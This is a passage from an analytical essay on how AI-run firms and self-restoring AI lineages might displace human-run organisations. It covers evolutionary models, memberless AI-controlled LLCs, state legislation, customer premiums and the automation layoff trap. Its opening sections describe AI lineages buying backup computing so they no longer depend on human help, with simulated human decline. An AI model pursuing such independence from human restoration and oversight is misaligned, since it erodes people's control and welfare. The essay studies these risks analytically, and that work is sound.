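AI lineages could become less dependent on people by investing in their own recovery, for example by paying for backup computing. Helping people and investing in backups both protect a lineage, and selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of growth lost. If people choose correctly 95% of the time and helping reduces growth by 10%, helping brings nine units of extra human restoration for each unit of growth lost. Once investment brings more than nine units of recovery for the same loss, the share of helpful activity falls from 15% to zero. The share doesn't decline before that point, so people get no warning that it is close.

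Growth can have the same effect without new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, a larger AI population gets less help per copy. Suppose people never choose wrongly and AI's capacity to restore itself starts at 5% of people's. Once the AI population has grown a little more than fourfold, selection no longer favours helping. The change is permanent if AI can keep growing without people. Otherwise, failures shrink the AI population from time to time, and selection can favour helping again.

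Restoring an AI-run firm could require engineers to repair a system, investors to provide new money or customers to come back after an outage. A firm that can repair itself and sells mostly to other AI-run firms would need little of this help, and no firm in the production web would need any.

### Who will do the checking?

Choosing which AI systems to support takes time and money, and everyone benefits from the results. A customer who spends an evening investigating an AI-run supplier does all the work but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. Checking is therefore a public good, and people have a reason to leave it to others.

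Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people. One type checks whether AI systems are helpful and favours those that are, while the other supports AI systems at random. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, the checkers always do worse, because only they spend resources on checking. Their share of the population falls towards zero, and selection eventually stops favouring helpful AI.

Checkers can survive if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only when there are enough of them to begin with. In the example with a 2% failure rate and a 10% cost, at least 71% of people would have to check, even if checkers never made mistakes and AI couldn't restore itself. With fewer checkers, AI gains nothing by helping, so checking brings no benefit.

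The model is probably least realistic in treating checking as a trait that people inherit. Societies usually pay for public goods in other ways, such as taxes that fund food inspectors. An inspector who checks suppliers for millions of customers removes most of the free-rider problem, though customers and investors still have to act on what the inspector finds. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result.

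### Some help may not be enough

Selection could favour AI that helps people, but not enough for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and unhelpful activity makes it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful. In the example above, selection favours at most 20%, so people would die out if AI could also grow faster than the human population without human help.

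If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction in this model. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer copies after each failure, so the AI population shrinks too and its harmful effects weaken.

When AI can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. Two of Lo and Zhao's simulations differed only in the timing of failures. In one, five early failures slowed the growth of the AI population, which gave the human population time to grow. More people could restore more copies, so helping became more worthwhile, and both populations kept growing. In the other, there was only one early failure, AI grew too fast, and the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 runs, people reached the safe path within ten human generations.

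These figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real costs, failure rates or effects on population. Lo and Zhao themselves present their thresholds as theoretical conditions. The model also leaves out wages, prices and ownership, so it can't show whether people would be poor long before the population fell.

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI populations became less helpful slowly. The populations started out mostly helpful, under conditions that favoured less help in the long run. After one human generation, or 50 AI generations, at least 87% of activity was still helpful on average in all three cases they tried, although the long-run shares were 48%, 38% and 20%. The median time to come within five percentage points of the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two AI generations a year.

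People would therefore have time to notice and respond, but decades of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it would last. The simulations also leave out learning, which made adaptation several times faster in Lo and Zhao's earlier model.

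## What could keep human-run organisations in place?

People who wanted to keep human-run organisations could pass laws, buy from human-run firms or press employers not to automate. How well this would work depends partly on how easily AI-run firms could move to another state or industry, or find customers who don't mind whether humans run the firm.

### Companies without people

An AI system doesn't need legal rights of its own to run a business, because a company already has them. A company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its owners can let software make its decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that under US law a company can even continue with no human owners at all. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules:

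1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software's equipment and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the LLC without members.

The dispute is about whether an LLC can continue without members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can change or remove this limit. New York's law allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

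In his replies to Bayern, Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern answers that a founder could avoid the problem by creating two LLCs that own each other. It is also unclear who could challenge such a company. Someone who sold it a house, for example, would have received the full price and so would have little reason to complain.

Most owners have no reason to go this far, because they would be giving away the profits. An owner who remains the only member and never overrules the software has an AI-run company without relying on Bayern's argument.

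### Competition for company registrations

Bayern accepts that legislators could close this route. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that they would, because governments compete to register companies. A business can register in one US state and trade in another, and courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to its internal affairs. If a state banned software from controlling companies, founders who wanted such a company would register it elsewhere, and the state would lose registrations.

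Existing rules are also weakly enforced. Delaware requires directors to be people, but LoPucki filed the 2016 tax report of a Delaware company with no directors, and the online form didn't ask for one. The state took the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. LoPucki thinks effective control would require direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on software control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners and automatic tracing of money across borders. The main worry in *Algorithmic Entities* is crime, since nobody can imprison software. A shop with a known owner and an AI manager is less of a problem, because the owner can still be sued.

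At least nine US state legislatures have introduced or passed bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill, although The Regulatory Review still listed that bill as pending in June.

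Denying AI personhood does little to stop AI-run companies, because the company remains the legal person. The *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, would go further by barring AI systems from being officers, directors or managers of companies.

By contrast, Delaware, which LoPucki describes as the most successful seller of company registrations, is considering a law that would create an "artificial intelligence company". *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a supervised trial. It would need only one human, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026). The law was still a proposal as of mid-November, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes an unresolved question about transparency.

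Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also sent his country's Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These proposals fit LoPucki's prediction, but the US federal government could still intervene. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the plan. A federal ban would be harder to avoid than a state one, though a company could still register abroad.

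A rule that every company must have one human manager would mainly affect very small firms. If that person cost $50,000 a year, this would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, and half of revenue for one with $100,000. But if the same person could manage a thousand companies, the cost would fall to $50 each, and there would be almost no real oversight.

Rules about the work itself are harder to escape. If a state requires a licensed person to approve every building plan, a company registered elsewhere must follow that rule when it sells plans there. Such rules could keep human approval in place for services people have to buy locally. Bookkeeping is easier to buy from another country, so a similar rule might send customers to AI-run firms abroad. Governments might also relax their rules if they feared falling behind rival states.

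Sales and registration figures could show whether a state's ban on AI-run firms worked. If the firms registered in a neighbouring state but kept gaining customers in the state with the ban, the ban would have changed only where they registered. If their share of sales stopped rising there but kept growing in similar states, the ban would have slowed or stopped displacement.

### Would customers pay more for people?

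Even if the law allowed AI-run firms everywhere, customers could refuse to use them. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, suggest that law practices, design studios, accountants and advisers can charge more if they keep human specialists, who tailor the work, check it and answer for it. They cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI. The experiment doesn't show how much more clients would pay for a human specialist, or whether customers in shops and restaurants also value human involvement.

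A preference for human service is also different from a preference for human-run firms. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, a human barista serves the coffee, but an AI agent orders the supplies. Someone who wants a friendly barista may not care who chose the bean supplier, so that preference would protect baristas' jobs but not café managers' jobs.

Customers who care whether humans run a company need a way to find out. Bayern notes that LLC law doesn't require a company to disclose its operating agreement before it buys a house, so the seller might never learn that software controls the buyer. A rule requiring AI-run companies to be labelled could therefore matter more to human-run firms than a rule about who sits on the board.

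In the cost model by Imas and colleagues, human-run firms last longer if customers will pay a fixed percentage more for them, but they still disappear eventually because the premium they need grows as AI gets cheaper. If a human-run firm charges $100 for a job and an AI-run rival charges $80, customers have to be willing to pay 25% more for the human-run firm. If the rival's price falls to $50, they have to be willing to pay twice as much, and if it falls to $10, ten times as much.

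In some purchases, the human contribution is the product. Most people who pay to watch a chess match between two grandmasters would not accept a match between two computers at a tenth of the price. If 5% of an industry's customers refused to use AI-run firms at any price, human-run firms could continue indefinitely, provided those customers brought in enough revenue to cover the firms' costs.

Researchers could measure customers' preference for human-run businesses by randomly varying both how much more a human-run business charges than an AI-run competitor and whether customers are told who runs each. They would need to repeat the test every few years, because the premium customers will pay might disappear as they get used to AI-run businesses. In that case, the preference would only delay the displacement of human-run firms.

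### Why firms may not hold back

Firms might limit automation out of self-interest, since laid-off workers have less to spend, but *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that automate even though they understand this.

Suppose an employee costs $100 a day and AI can do the same job for $30, a saving of $70. Employees who lose their jobs recover 20% of their pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Automating one job therefore cuts the worker's daily income by $80 and the industry's daily sales by $40. If there are eight equal firms, only $5 of that lost revenue falls on the firm that automates.

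Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into a job starts at zero and rises by $1 a day for each percentage point of jobs already automated. The share that each firm automates is then

(s − ℓ/N)/k

where s is the saving, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per automated job, N is the number of firms and k is 100, the extra cost for the hardest job. Each firm automates 65% of its jobs. If the eight firms acted as one, they would count the full $40 and stop at 30%.

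| Jobs automated by every firm | Change in daily profit per original job |
| --- | --- |
| None | $0 |
| 30% | +$4.50 |
| 65% | −$1.63 |

All eight firms end up worse off than if none had automated, but a promise to stop at 30% of jobs wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Even if six of the firms made a binding agreement to act together, they would automate 40% of their jobs, and the other two would still automate 65%.

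The outcome is better in concentrated industries because each firm bears more of the damage. If AI saved only $10 a job, no firm would automate in an industry with four or fewer firms. With five, each firm's share of the loss would be $8, less than the saving, so firms would begin to automate. Concentration can therefore keep people in their jobs, but only while the saving from AI is small.

A basic income or a tax on profits would leave firms' choices unchanged, because neither affects the gain from automating one more job. A tax of $35 on each automated job would cut the share to 30%, since firms would then pay for the losses they cause their rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* also warns that a tax in a single country could push automation abroad, and suggests international coordination or a charge at the border.

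The trap depends on what happens to laid-off workers. If they found better-paid work, they would spend more, and firms would automate too little rather than too much. The trap also requires layoffs across much of the economy, because workers in one industry usually buy little of what that industry makes. If they spent 1% of their income on its products instead of half, each automated job would reduce the industry's sales by only 80 cents.

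Cutting costs normally raises profits, so falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, unless something else, such as a recession, had caused the fall.

### When keeping people and automating are both stable

In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms may have a good reason to keep their staff. All of them use AI. Some keep a team of specialists to work with it, while others let it replace part or all of the team. A team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the team's salaries are a fixed cost, whereas an automated firm pays for AI only when it has work to do. Keeping the team is worthwhile if

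κ × M > payroll saved by automating

where M is the firm's sales and κ (kappa) is the extra fraction of each dollar that a firm with a team keeps.

Suppose a team costs $100,000 a year and automation replaces all of it. A firm with a team keeps 85 cents of each dollar, and an automated firm keeps 40 cents, so κ is 0.45. Customers from outside the region spend $200,000 a year at each firm. Workers spend half of their wages on local services, which adds $50,000 per firm if every firm has a team. The firms' owners live elsewhere. A single firm then earns these yearly profits:

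| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm keeps its team | $112,500 | $70,000 |
| This firm automates | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so if they all have teams, a firm has no reason to automate. If they have all automated, no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone, although each would earn $32,500 more if they all did.

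Firms that look only at current profits will therefore move towards teams if more than 44% of firms already have them, and towards automation if fewer do. Firms that look ahead may instead act on what they expect others to do. Suppose a firm can reorganise once every five years on average, at no cost, and discounts future profits at 10% a year. If between 7% and 74% of firms have teams, firms will then either rebuild their teams or automate, depending on which they expect others to do.

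A temporary shock can also have a permanent effect. If a recession cut outside spending by 15%, automating would become the better choice even in a region where every firm had a team. Once the firms had automated, no firm would rebuild its team alone, even if outside spending returned to its old level.

In this model, human teams last only while they add enough to the quality of the work, and better AI makes them easier to displace. If an automated firm could keep 43 cents of each dollar instead of 40, the dividing line would rise from 44% of firms having human teams to 76%, so a region at 60% would start to automate. Above 45 cents, automation would be the only stable outcome.

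Automation can also spread between industries. If AI replaced well-paid staff in an industry where it was plainly better, those people would spend less at local law and design firms. Those firms might then automate too, even though their own teams still did better work than AI alone.

Banerjee and Wang propose payments from automated firms to firms that keep teams, much as some carmakers buy credits from makers of electric cars under Californian rules. In the example, if 20% of firms had teams, each automated firm would pay $4,900 a year and each firm with a team would receive $19,600. The payments would stop once every firm had a team, because firms would then keep their teams without them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, automation is every firm's best choice whatever the others do, so the tax has to continue as long as lost wages reduce sales.

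Researchers could test which model is closer to the truth by comparing similar towns after one of them suffers a temporary shock. If the towns still differed in their use of human teams years later, despite having the same AI and similar wages, that would favour Banerjee and Wang's model. If they converged, that would suggest that automation settles at the same level largely regardless of history.

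Keeping human teams would not necessarily keep firms human-run. A design studio could retain all its designers while AI chose its clients and set its prices.

### Can people take the work back?

Reversing displacement would require people who could still do the work. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy others who are doing better. The value of working alone equals the person's skill, which rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 without it. The value of working with AI is a benefit b minus 0.25 times the share of people who use AI, because AI users' work becomes more alike and so less valuable.

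If everyone starts out fully skilled, people switch to AI only when b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, they have lost their skill, and working alone has a payoff of zero. Using AI then has a payoff of b − 0.25, so nobody goes back until b falls below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 1, both ways of working are stable. When Frigerio and colleagues let people occasionally switch at random, people move to AI when b reaches about 0.925 and return to working alone only when it falls to about 0.325.

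That version assumes that everyone who works without AI has the population's average skill, but people who keep working without AI stay in practice. When the model tracks each person's skill, and skills change about as fast as people's habits, AI takes over at about 0.96 and people return at about 0.79. Lost skills still make a return harder, but much less than in the earlier version. The population may instead split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI.

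If people kept at least 80% of their skill without practice, there would be no range in which both outcomes were stable. But if AI systems produced more varied work, adoption would be harder to reverse, because AI users would lose less by resembling one another.

The evidence on real skills is mostly short-term. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help with mathematics and reading improved people's results but could leave them doing worse once it was taken away. Research on skill decay suggests that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill within weeks or months. None of this shows how well a manager would run a company after leaving the decisions to AI for ten years.

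Recovering lost management skills may be harder for an organisation than for a person, because the organisation might have no experienced managers left to pass on its routines. It would have to hire from human-run rivals or start from scratch. Even a few surviving human-run firms could therefore be valuable as places where people still learn to manage.

Experienced managers may delay displacement at first, since AI has to outperform people whose skills are still fresh. Once AI has taken over, people lose those skills, which makes displacement harder to undo. Researchers could learn how much harder by following firms that suddenly lose their AI managers because of a long outage, a steep price rise or a ban. If people matched the firms' earlier results within a few months, lost skills would be a minor obstacle. If most of the firms closed or waited for the AI to come back, governments that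 wanted to keep human management as an option would have to preserve some of it in advance.
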